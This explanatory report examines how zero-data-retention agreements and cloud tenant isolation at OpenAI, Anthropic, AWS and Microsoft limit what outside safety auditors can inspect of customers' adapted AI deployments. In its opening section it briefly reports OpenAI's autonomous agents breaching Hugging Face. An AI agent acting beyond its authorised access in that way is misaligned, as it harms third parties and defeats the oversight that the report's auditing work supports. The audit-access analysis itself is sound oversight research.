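# Zero Data Retention and Tenant Isolation: What an AI Auditor Can Reach Through the Developer

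## What enterprise customers change in an AI model, and who holds the result

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement that an AI model provider will not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, subject to listed exceptions. Tenant isolation separates one customer's data and models from those of other customers and, in some arrangements, from the company that trained the model. Organisations with confidential material ask for both when they buy AI models and adapt them to their own work.

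The same protections limit what an outsider can learn about an adapted model. An auditor who assesses the safety of deployed models usually gets access through the company that trained them, and that company may see little of what its customers have built. In some cases it has no means of looking, and in others it has agreed not to use the means it has. The auditor has to find out which, because an agreement can be renegotiated, but doing so won't recover records that don't exist.

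### The four parties

The customer buys access to a model and adapts it. An insurer, for example, might build an assistant for its claims staff. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the base model. If the model runs on another company's servers, such as Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's, that company is the cloud host. The auditor is an outside party that assesses the safety of deployed models, and it gets its access from the developer unless someone else grants it.

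*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". At present, though, developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they have a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent investigation that took place after OpenAI's autonomous agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

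The parties form a chain:

customer → cloud host (if there is one) → developer → auditor

Information about an adapted model passes from the customer, such as an insurer, to the developer, sometimes through a cloud host, and then to the auditor. It can stop at any point. If the insurer calls the developer's own service, its prompts go to the developer. If it uses a cloud host, the prompts reach the host and may go no further. The auditor receives only what the developer has and is willing to share.

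A product's name does not reliably show which company handles the customer's data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of 9 September 2026, Anthropic is the data processor (the party that handles data on the customer's behalf) for its own service, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company has that role. An insurer that buys Claude through Amazon may therefore be sending its prompts to Anthropic or to Amazon, depending on whether it chose Claude Platform on AWS or Bedrock. In Microsoft Foundry, the arrangement depends on the model, since Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models there and, as it stated on 1 May 2026, does not make customers' prompts or training data available to OpenAI.

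### What customers add, and where it sits

An adaptation is anything a customer adds that changes how the model behaves. An adapted deployment is a base model in use with one customer's adaptations. Its parts are often stored in different places.

Fine-tuning is further training on the customer's own examples, typically prompts paired with the answers the customer wants. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The tuned model normally stays on the provider's systems. OpenAI keeps fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them (6 November 2026), and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, creates a private copy of the model for the customer who tunes it (10 August 2026). OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning on its own platform. Existing customers will be unable to start new self-serve jobs from 6 January 2027, and OpenAI will switch off fine-tuned models when it retires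 their base models, which is scheduled for 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (schedule as of 18 November 2026).

Standing instructions are text that the customer's application sends with each request. The insurer might tell its assistant never to quote a settlement figure. The customer usually keeps this text in its own software, and the provider sees it only as part of a request. OpenAI has also offered to store reusable prompts, but that service ends on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI advises customers to move the text into their application code.

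When a customer connects documents to a model, the system searches them for passages relevant to the user's question and adds those passages to the prompt. The model's weights don't change. Either the customer or the provider may store the documents. In one Foundry feature, they remain in the data source the customer designates, and Microsoft doesn't create a duplicate store (1 May 2026). Files that a customer uploads to an OpenAI vector store, a searchable index, stay with OpenAI until the customer deletes them. Even when the insurer keeps the documents in its own storage, the model receives the retrieved passages in the prompt.

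Memory consists of notes that a model writes in one session and reads in a later one. Anthropic offers two versions, which differ in who holds the notes. With its memory tool, the model requests a file operation and the customer's application carries it out, so the customer decides where the notes go (Anthropic, 9 September 2026). With Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent, Anthropic holds the notes in memory stores that customers create through its interface and attach to sessions (Anthropic, *Using agent memory*, 7 June 2026). These stores come with a log of which agent and session produced each memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* (April 2026) presents this log as useful to customers, and an auditor would want it too.

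Tools let a model do more than write text, such as run code or look up a claim in a database. Some run on the customer's machines, some run on the provider's, and others belong to outside companies. OpenAI warns its customers that data a model sends to an outside company's tool server falls under that company's retention policy. A company other than the four parties can therefore hold some of the data.

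### Why tests of the base model are not enough

An auditor who tests only the base model is testing something the insurer's staff never use. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour even when the training examples contain nothing harmful, although the size and even the direction of the measured effect can depend on the benchmark and the evaluator. Instructions, documents and tools also change what the model receives and what it can do. For example, a model can make a wrong payment only if it is connected to a payments system.

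Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole system by one part in isolation. At the second of their four levels of assurance, auditors verify that the model and systems they examined are the ones actually in deployment. That check is hard to pass when customers have adapted the deployment, and its result soon goes out of date, because a customer can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon and an agent with memory changes its own working material as it runs. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, and they want auditors to state explicitly the conditions under which each finding holds, such as the model version and the safety configuration.

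### Three meanings of "access"

The word "access" covers three abilities that do not come as a set.

An auditor can read stored data, such as a log, an uploaded file or a saved conversation, only if the record exists and the auditor has permission to open it and, if it is encrypted, a key. By default OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days (6 November 2026). For a customer with Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI leaves that content out of the logs, with some exceptions. Outside those exceptions, OpenAI cannot use the logs to give an auditor last week's prompts.

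Software can inspect a prompt while the model processes it, even if no one stores the prompt. In ordinary operation, the machine running the model has to hold the prompt in usable form until it has answered. Microsoft says (1 May 2026) that it stores no prompts for human reviewers from customers it approves for modified abuse monitoring, but that automated review may still examine those prompts as they arrive.

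Testing the adapted model remains possible. The tester sends its own questions and scores the answers, so it needs none of the customer's prompts. Microsoft evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful responses this way and logs only whether each model is deployable. But a test keeps customer data private only if no person sees the answers or the answers contain nothing confidential. Goyal and colleagues note that people can extract training data from a model through ordinary query access alone, and an assistant with connected documents may quote those documents.

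A party may have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, according to AWS's *Data retention* (23 October 2026), AWS keeps prompts and responses from Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to the model. Anthropic does not receive the content, so AWS can read the stored data and Anthropic cannot.

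Existing descriptions of auditor access do not cover this, because they concern the developer's own model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending questions and seeing answers), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals) and white-box access (a full view, with the ability to fine-tune). An auditor with white-box access to a base model could still be unable to question the insurer's assistant.

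### Contractual and technical barriers

A contractual barrier exists where the developer could look but has agreed not to, like a landlord who keeps a spare key but has promised in the lease to stay out. A technical barrier exists where the developer lacks the record, key or system access it would need, so it could not look whatever it had agreed to.

AWS describes a technical barrier in Bedrock that keeps out the model's developer. AWS runs a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region, copies the provider's software into it and gives the provider no access to the account. As a result, according to AWS's *Data protection* (3 June 2026), model providers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and completions. The barrier does not keep out AWS, whose own team operates the account. An auditor told that "the data is isolated" therefore needs to know which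 party is kept from which data.

The barriers between a developer and customer content can also change. Bedrock still has a retired setting that once meant a customer had agreed to share content with the model provider, and AWS states that it does not support such sharing "today" (23 October 2026). An auditor should therefore date any finding that a developer cannot see something.

ZDR is harder to classify because it starts as a contractual barrier and becomes a technical one. While a request is in progress, the provider has the text, and only its agreement and its own settings prevent it from writing that text to disk. Once the request is over and no copy exists, the provider cannot read the text even if the customer asks it to. An auditor who wants evidence from a ZDR customer therefore has to arrange it before the request is processed.

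The distinction also affects how an auditor should treat a developer that doesn't provide access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A developer that never received the insurer's prompts has not refused access to them. One that holds them and cites its promise to the insurer has a justification, but the insurer could release it from that promise, so the auditor can fairly ask whether anyone has asked the insurer to do so.

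### The most an auditor can get through the developer

This chain implies that an auditor admitted by the developer gets at most what the developer has. If Anthropic never receives the insurer's prompts on Bedrock, an auditor can't get them from Anthropic, even with a confidentiality agreement and a week at its offices. An auditor can also get much less than the developer has, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation. The limit applies to each ability separately. A developer with no stored prompts may still be able to run tests on a fine-tuned model that it hosts, and can let an auditor do the same.

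One way the inference can fail is that another party gives the auditor access. The insurer holds its own instructions, its documents and perhaps the assistant's memory, and can open an account for an auditor without the developer handing over any of them. A cloud host may hold records that the developer lacks, as AWS does for Claude Fable 5, although its obligations to the customer may stop it from sharing them.

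The other is that tests or analyses run without anyone reading the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two working cases built on software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In one, the video platform Dailymotion loaded data about its recommendations onto a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data on which to develop their code. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers learned that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The method hid the underlying records from the researchers but not from Dailymotion, which could read its own data.

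The other case went further. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute placed a model and a set of biology questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that certifies what code it has run. The institute could not see the model's weights, Anthropic could not see the questions, and the evaluation took under two hours once both were in place. Hiding the questions matters because a developer that has seen an auditor's tests can train its models on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current practice neglects the auditor's need for privacy.

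Neither case is close to a routine audit of adapted deployments. The enclave trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public dataset as stand-ins, and Beers and Toner expect the largest models to need significant engineering work. They also note that in deployments so far, the system's owner could approve or reject every question. Neither trial included a further party like the insurer, which would have its own data to protect and its own approval to give.

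## Reading a zero-data-retention agreement: what is still stored

Each provider applies zero data retention (ZDR) to only some of its products and features and, despite the name, stores certain data even where ZDR applies.

An auditor can read such an agreement by working through four questions:

1. Who approved it, and for which accounts? Ask for the approval and a list of the organisations, projects or workspaces it applies to.
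2. Which products and features does it cover? Compare the provider's list of eligible features with those the adapted deployment uses.
3. What does the provider store anyway? Look for exceptions for legal demands, suspected misuse and child safety, and for temporary copies.
4. Who can change it? The provider may reserve the right to withdraw ZDR, and the customer's own administrators may be able to switch it off.

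### OpenAI: two kinds of record

OpenAI distinguishes between abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps to detect misuse, and application state, which is the data a feature must store to work. A customer can have its content removed from the logs and still have a lot of application state on OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI can keep the logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers need OpenAI's prior approval to use either of two controls that limit what goes into the logs (6 November 2026). Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes the customer's content for every type of API request, apart from rare cases involving images and files, and leaves features working as usual. ZDR excludes the same content and also stops some features from storing application state.

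The difference matters for the Responses API, which applications use to get answers from a model. By default, it stores response data for at least 30 days. That default still applies to a customer with Modified Abuse Monitoring, so OpenAI may have last week's answers even though its logs don't contain them. For a customer with ZDR, OpenAI treats storage as turned off for every request, even one that asks for it. An auditor who hears that a customer is "out of the logs" should ask which of the two controls the customer has.

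Under both controls, OpenAI says it excludes customer content from its logs, but it does not promise to exclude the metadata it derives from that content, such as classifier outputs.

OpenAI publishes the retention terms for 28 API endpoints, the addresses to which software sends particular types of request. These are the ones that matter most for an adapted deployment:

| Feature | Abuse monitoring log, by default | Application state | Eligible for ZDR |
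|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completions | 30 days | None, with exceptions | Yes, with limits |
| Responses | 30 days | At least 30 days by default; none under ZDR, with exceptions | Yes, with limits |
| Fine-tuning jobs | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Files | 30 days | Until deleted or expired | No |
| Vector stores (searchable document indexes) | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Conversations (stored threads) | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
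| Agents | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Batches (requests queued for later) | 30 days | Until deleted | No |

Switching on ZDR doesn't make the ineligible features stateless. If the customer uses one, OpenAI may store whatever that feature needs.

Suppose the insurer has ZDR and fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's platform. It uploads a file of old claims paired with approved decisions, which OpenAI keeps until the insurer deletes it or it expires. OpenAI also keeps the fine-tuning job until it is deleted. The tuned model remains on OpenAI's systems, but when claims staff use it through the Responses API, ZDR means OpenAI does not store their questions or the answers. OpenAI therefore can't tell an auditor what the assistant told a particular claimant, though the auditor can ask about the model and perhaps about the examples used to train it.

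Deletion dates are also worth requesting, because OpenAI keeps vector stores and threads from its older Assistants API until 30 days after the customer deletes them, or indefinitely if the customer never does.

Both sides can change the arrangement. The customer's administrators can set a single project to "None", which disables the controls for that project while the rest of the organisation keeps ZDR. OpenAI may make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after notifying them in writing. It may then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs that people cannot review unless the law requires it. Where it is investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep flagged content that its staff can read. An auditor should ask whether the customer has received such a notice.

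OpenAI requires customers that want their data stored outside the United States to get approval for these retention controls. Customers that store their data in Europe or Japan are therefore likely to be underrepresented in OpenAI's content logs, and an auditor who samples those logs shouldn't assume the sample represents all enterprise use.

### Anthropic: ineligible features still work

Anthropic must approve ZDR separately for each organisation (25 November 2026). If the insurer opens a second organisation for a new subsidiary, that organisation starts without ZDR.

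The agreement covers the Messages API, through which applications normally call Claude, and a token-counting service. Most features that finish their work within one request are eligible, including web search and reading a PDF sent with the prompt. Features that store something are mostly ineligible:

- Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days.
- It keeps data from code-execution containers for up to 30 days.
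- It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire.

The memory tool is eligible for zero data retention because the customer's application stores the notes. Managed Agents are not eligible because Anthropic keeps the session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic now makes an exception for agents that customers host themselves. If the insurer wants its assistant to remember earlier claims, its choice between these products determines whether Anthropic has transcripts for an auditor to request.

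A ZDR customer can still call an ineligible feature. Anthropic describes this as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement" for that data (9 September 2026). Under its separate arrangement for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, Anthropic instead rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature and returns an error. A hospital with that arrangement would usually find out at once, but an engineer at the insurer could start uploading files under a ZDR account without anyone noticing. The signed agreement is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic holds, and a list of the features the customer has called is much better.

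Anthropic also keeps some data from eligible features. It told ZDR customers on 2 September 2026 that it retains the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label content as potentially harmful, to enforce its usage policy. It may retain prompts and responses where the law requires it. If its automated systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years.

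Anthropic's description of that last exception on 7 June 2026 allowed it to retain data "to combat Usage Policy violations and malicious uses". By September, the description referred instead to data that Anthropic's automated systems had flagged. It is easier to verify that data was flagged than why it was retained, but the systems can flag innocent material. If a classifier mistook an insurer's fraud investigation for fraud, the current wording would let Anthropic keep the exchange for two years.

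Flagged records may be the only prompts Anthropic has from a ZDR customer. They are a poor sample of the customer's use because they include only what the classifiers caught.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* (24 November 2026) explains that the company's most capable models fall outside ZDR unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. A customer can enable 30-day retention in one workspace to use these models and keep ZDR in the others. An organisation "with ZDR" may therefore have a workspace without it, so the auditor should ask which retention setting applies to the workspace where the assistant runs.

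### Amazon Bedrock: a setting the customer chooses

On Bedrock the customer chooses a retention setting, and AWS checks it against what each model requires. AWS describes five settings (23 November 2026):

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS writes no prompts or responses to durable storage and refuses requests to models that require retention. |
| `default` | AWS follows the model's own policy and may retain data for safety. The model's developer does not receive it. |
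| `aws_review` | AWS may retain content and have people review it, for models whose developer requires human review. |
| `provider_data_share` | A retired setting that once permitted sharing with the developer. AWS now handles the data as under `aws_review`. |
| `inherit` | The customer makes no choice at this level, so a broader setting applies. |

The setting `none` is stricter than a ZDR agreement that still lets customers use features ZDR doesn't cover. If the insurer chooses `none` and calls a model that requires retention, the request fails. AWS, in coordination with the model's developer, can approve a customer for ZDR on a model that would otherwise require retention.

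Mistakes are most likely with `inherit`, the starting value for new accounts and projects. AWS checks the project's setting, then the account's setting in that region (a group of Amazon data centres), then the model's default, and applies the first value other than `inherit`. If the insurer sets its account to `none` and leaves the project on `inherit`, `none` applies. But an account setting covers only one region. If the insurer sets `none` in Virginia and later runs the assistant in Stockholm without configuring anything there, each model's default applies.

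AWS also lets an organisation forbid its staff from choosing any value except `none`. But by AWS's description of `inherit`, a region that nobody has configured would still use the model's default, so an auditor should ask for the setting in force. On one of Bedrock's two endpoints, the customer can query a model to see its current setting, where that setting came from and which settings the model accepts. The other endpoint doesn't show this information for individual models.

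A request can also include an instruction not to store the response. Under `default`, this doesn't guarantee zero retention, because AWS may still keep the data for safety review in a form the customer can't retrieve. The insurer could find no records of its own and wrongly report that none exist.

The terms behind these settings have changed quickly. On 3 June 2026, AWS stated in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it did not store prompts or responses and that no person reviewed them. By 4 November, AWS was keeping flagged traffic from most OpenAI models on Bedrock for up to 30 days, though eligible customers could get full ZDR on request. It was keeping all traffic from some Claude models for the same period.

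### Where retained Claude data on Bedrock goes

Published accounts differ on whether AWS passes the retained Claude data to Anthropic. When AWS announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it warned customers who opted into retention that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Securosis, a security research firm, concluded the next day that Bedrock had become a passthrough. A week after the announcement, AWS's documentation said the data was shared with Anthropic for up to 30 days. However, the 23 October version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data is stored in AWS.

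The dates largely explain the disagreement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records in *AWS Service Terms* (2026) that AWS revised its terms on 2 September. It preserves the deleted text, in which customers instructed AWS to transfer their content to Anthropic. On 7 September, AWS (2026) introduced `aws_review`, called the sharing setting "legacy" and stated that Bedrock does not share customers' data with the model provider. In their latest pages, AWS (23 November) and Anthropic (25 November) both say that the retained data is kept in AWS's environment.

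An auditor should therefore not expect Anthropic to hold prompts that customers send through Bedrock today. The period between June and September is less certain, because the June documents show that AWS asked for permission to share, but not whether it sent any particular customer's prompts. An auditor examining an incident from that summer would have to ask both companies for their transfer records.

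Customers who chose `provider_data_share` in June can leave it in place, and it still gives them access to the models that require review. They have granted a permission that AWS does not use. Because they have never withdrawn their consent, whether Anthropic can reach the retained data depends on AWS's current practice.

None of this applies to Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data.

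### Suspected child abuse images, temporary copies and outside tools

OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when a customer submits them. If the scan detects a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even if the customer has ZDR. AWS may also store and review an image it flags on Bedrock, solely to determine whether it is such material, and may report it to the authorities.

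An insurer handling injury claims may send photographs of hurt children. If a classifier wrongly flags one, a reviewer at OpenAI could see it despite the ZDR agreement. A customer that tells an auditor "nobody at the provider can ever see our data" is overstating its protection, even if no reviewer ever sees its data.

Temporary copies are more common. Providers cache the intermediate numbers that a model computes while reading a long prompt, to avoid processing the same prompt repeatedly. OpenAI may keep these encrypted for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Anthropic holds its version in memory and deletes it soon after it expires. OpenAI also has a background mode for slow requests, which stores the response on disk for roughly ten minutes so that the customer can collect it. An auditor who arrives weeks later will find none of these copies.

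When a customer asks Claude for answers in a fixed format, Anthropic caches the template for up to 24 hours after its last use, so an insurer that uses the same template every working day may keep it in the cache for most of the year. Templates don't contain prompts or answers, but field names such as "suspected_fraud" reveal something about the application. Anthropic tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of their templates.

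The agreement does not cover data that the model sends to another company's tools. Anthropic's connector for outside tool servers is not eligible for ZDR. ZDR customers can have Claude fetch web pages, but Anthropic warns that the websites may keep the requested URLs. These outside records may show an auditor that the assistant looked up a claimant on a given day, even when the developer has no record of the conversation, but the auditor would have to get them from someone other than the developer.

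### What a court order could reach

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's June 2025 statement, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers using eligible endpoints under ZDR. OpenAI said it had never stored prompts or answers under ZDR, so it had nothing to preserve. Its obligation to keep new logs under the order ended on 26 September 2025.

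The court overrode OpenAI's promise to delete ordinary API customers' logs after 30 days. The promise was contractual, and the logs existed, so a judge could order OpenAI to keep them. OpenAI created no logs for ZDR customers, so it has none to give a court or an auditor.

The protection is limited. OpenAI still stores a ZDR customer's uploaded files and fine-tuned models, so a court could order it to preserve them. A legal demand could also affect future requests. Anthropic expressly reserves the right to retain even ZDR customers' data where the law requires it, so it could have to start keeping records it would not otherwise have kept.

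The preserved logs would not have been open to an auditor either. OpenAI said it stored them separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them, as needed to meet its legal obligations. An auditor who learns that a developer has kept old logs because of a lawsuit should not assume that the logs may be used for anything else.

If an audit needs records, a ZDR customer can create them. On OpenAI's platform, the customer could run the assistant on invented claims for a week in a separate project with ZDR switched off. The auditor could then examine complete conversations while real claimants' data remained under ZDR.

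### Two common misreadings

Data that is not used for training may still be stored, though people often take "not used for training" to mean "not stored". OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* (8 June 2026) states that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and separately that qualifying organisations can choose how long it retains that data. In the list of 28 endpoints, OpenAI answers "No" to use for training for every one, including those for files and fine-tuning jobs, which it stores until the customer deletes them. An auditor therefore cannot tell from an insurer's assurance that "OpenAI doesn't train on our claims" whether OpenAI has the claims.

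The other common mistake is to apply one product's terms to the whole account. Suppose the insurer has ZDR for the API calls that its assistant makes to Claude. The agreement doesn't cover an engineer who pastes a claim into the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers, or a manager who discusses the claim in the Claude Enterprise chat application. If another team uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS's settings apply to its requests. As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic distinguishes between a version of Claude on Google Cloud that it manages and one that Google manages, and Anthropic is the data processor only for the version it manages. An auditor who is told only "We use Claude on Google Cloud, with ZDR" therefore can't tell which company to ask.

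## Finding out who hosts a fine-tuned model and who can run it

Even when a customer's past conversations no longer exist, an auditor can ask the customer's model new questions if someone who can run it agrees to help. Depending on the arrangement, that could be the developer, a cloud host or only the customer. The auditor therefore has to find out where the model's weights are and who operates the machines that run them.

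| Where the model runs | Base weights | Fine-tuned weights | Provider's logs | Who administers the machines | Who could run a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own platform | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Customer or developer |
| A cloud host | Developer, with a copy at the host | Host | Host | Host | Customer or host |
| The customer's own network | Developer, with a copy on the network | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | Customer, or someone it admits |

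Some services that customers buy through a cloud company belong in the top row, because the developer operates them.

### The developer's own platform

When the insurer fine-tunes a model on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI keeps the weights and operates the machines. It could send the tuned model test questions without technical help from the insurer. The main barrier is its agreement with the insurer, which might not permit this.

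If OpenAI ran the test alone, it would still leave out anything the insurer keeps in its own software, such as the instruction never to quote a settlement figure. To test the assistant as claims staff use it, the auditor needs the insurer either to supply those instructions or to run the test.

OpenAI is ending this arrangement. It closed fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, but they have had few models to choose from. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer complained that training on example answers worked only with versions of GPT-4.1. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers, worked only with o4-mini.

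As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI plans to shut down tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027, although it may sell some customers dedicated capacity for longer. An auditor who plans to test the insurer's model in February could be too late. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through its standard API, so the weights may still exist. An auditor who misses the date should ask whether OpenAI still has the model and could run it. The auditor will also need separate testing software, because OpenAI is closing its own evaluation tools on 30 November 2026.

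After OpenAI's announcement in May, the software company Tessl reported that customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The source is a vendor's blog, so an auditor should confirm with Google and Amazon which versions customers can tune now. Google both develops Gemini and operates Vertex AI, so a tuned Gemini model stays with its developer. A Claude model tuned on Bedrock stays with Amazon, so an auditor should ask Amazon for it rather than Anthropic.

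### Cloud hosts that keep the developer out

AWS keeps developers out of Bedrock with what it calls Model Deployment Accounts. For Claude, the process that AWS described on 3 June 2026 works like this:

1. Anthropic delivers a model to AWS.
2. AWS makes a "deep copy" of Anthropic's software in a deployment account that Anthropic cannot enter. The copy includes the software for training the model as well as the software for running it.
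3. The insurer sends its requests to Bedrock, where the copy answers them out of Anthropic's sight. The traffic stays on AWS's network, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

The training software lets AWS fine-tune Claude without sending the insurer's examples to Anthropic. Anthropic can let an auditor test its original base model, but it can't query the insurer's version. The insurer can query that version from its own AWS account. AWS operates the machines, so it may also be able to query it, within the limits of its agreement with the insurer.

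Microsoft makes similar commitments about Azure Direct Models, a category of models in Foundry that includes OpenAI's. It promises to keep customers' prompts and training data from OpenAI and the other developers in this category. It also says (1 May 2026) that the models do not interact with services that OpenAI operates, such as the OpenAI API. Unlike AWS, Microsoft mostly says that it keeps developers out, without explaining how. An auditor should ask who can enter the systems that run OpenAI's models before calling Microsoft's barrier technical.

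Microsoft also says a fine-tuned model is available only for the customer's use. That rules out use by other customers and OpenAI, but Microsoft can still run the model, and does so in its automatic safety tests.

The customer can run the fine-tuned model too, and may be able to give an auditor a separate place to do so. *Enterprise Best Practices for Fine-Tuning Azure OpenAI Models* (jakeatmsft, 2025), a guide on Microsoft's Foundry blog, describes companies that train a model in one central Azure resource and deploy it to others, which can be in a different tenant (an organisation's separate area of Azure). The insurer might deploy its model in a tenant set up for the audit, where the auditor could question it without entering the systems that hold claims data. According to the guide, Azure may remove tuned models that nobody has used for more than 15 days, so an auditor who wants a model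 the insurer has just withdrawn should ask for it quickly.

The evidence for Claude on Google's cloud is less direct. On Microsoft's support forum, Sondre (2026), in *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure*, quoted Anthropic's documentation for its Cowork product, which limited the assurance "no conversation data sent to Anthropic" to customers who run Claude on Vertex AI or Bedrock. This is Anthropic's description of Google's service, passed on by a customer, so an auditor should ask Google who operates the accounts that run Claude and whether Anthropic's staff can enter them. The answer may depend on the version, since by 25 November 2026 Anthropic itself was managing one version of Claude on Google Cloud.

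### Cloud services that the developer operates

A customer can buy Claude through Amazon or Microsoft and still have Anthropic run it. With Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS checks the customer's login, controls access and handles billing, while Anthropic operates the service. AWS tells customers that Anthropic processes their data outside the AWS boundary. Anthropic's more recent documentation limits that warning to workspaces created before 18 September 2026. Newer workspaces may therefore run inside AWS, but Anthropic still operates them.

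Claude in Foundry changed in a similar way. In April 2026, by Sondre's account, it ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. By June, Tech Wire Asia (2026) was describing a second option in which Azure's machines process the prompts and responses. Anthropic operates the service and handles the data under both options, as Microsoft also said when it announced general availability. The location of the machines therefore does not show whether the developer has access to the data.

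An address can also mislead about where a model runs. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that a customer can set up Claude in Foundry with a Swedish address and the service may still send the computation to the United States. InfoQ also quoted an engineer who expected German companies to find OpenAI's models on Azure much easier to approve than Claude, because Microsoft operates them. But Claude is easier for an auditor who works through the developer, because Anthropic runs the service and could give access to whatever it retains, whereas OpenAI receives nothing from Azure.

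An insurer that uses both models in Foundry needs two different audit requests, even though it has only one cloud supplier. The auditor should get the exact product name and hosting option for each model and, for Claude Platform on AWS, the date the customer created the workspace.

### Classified systems and other networks the customer controls

A lawsuit provides the best public evidence of what a developer can reach after delivering a model to someone else's network. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US Department of War (the government's current name for the defence department) from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing in part that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during military operations. Anthropic sued and filed declarations about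 what it could do.

The department uses Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trains for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, sets out how such a model reaches the department:

1. Anthropic provides the model to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud providers and the department test it before approving it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.
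3. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model.
4. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same testing before the department uses it.

Claude Gov has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, adds that the company cannot operate or access any of the systems that monitor the model during use. An auditor who wants the scores would have to ask the department or its contractors.

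The order also describes Anthropic's usage policy for the department as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could forbid a use but had no technical means of preventing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. A developer's statement that its policy prohibits something is therefore no evidence that a customer on such a network complies with it.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that it lacked access, but the government had just as strong an interest in proving the opposite and offered no evidence to rebut the declarations. The declarations are therefore better evidence than an assurance on a company's website, although they cover only this deployment.

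On 25 September a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic under a different statute, but its reasons don't contradict this account. It held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude when it trained restrictions into the model, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and on the possibility that it might supply updates. Anthropic has challenged the ruling (13 November 2026).

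So Anthropic can give an auditor evidence about what it trained and delivered, but not about what happened afterwards. If security rules allow, an auditor might get to test the version of Claude Gov that Anthropic delivered. Only the department or its contractors could confirm that the same version is in use and say what they have connected to it. The commercial version of Claude would be a poor substitute for Claude Gov, because Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the Gov models refuse less when they work with classified information.

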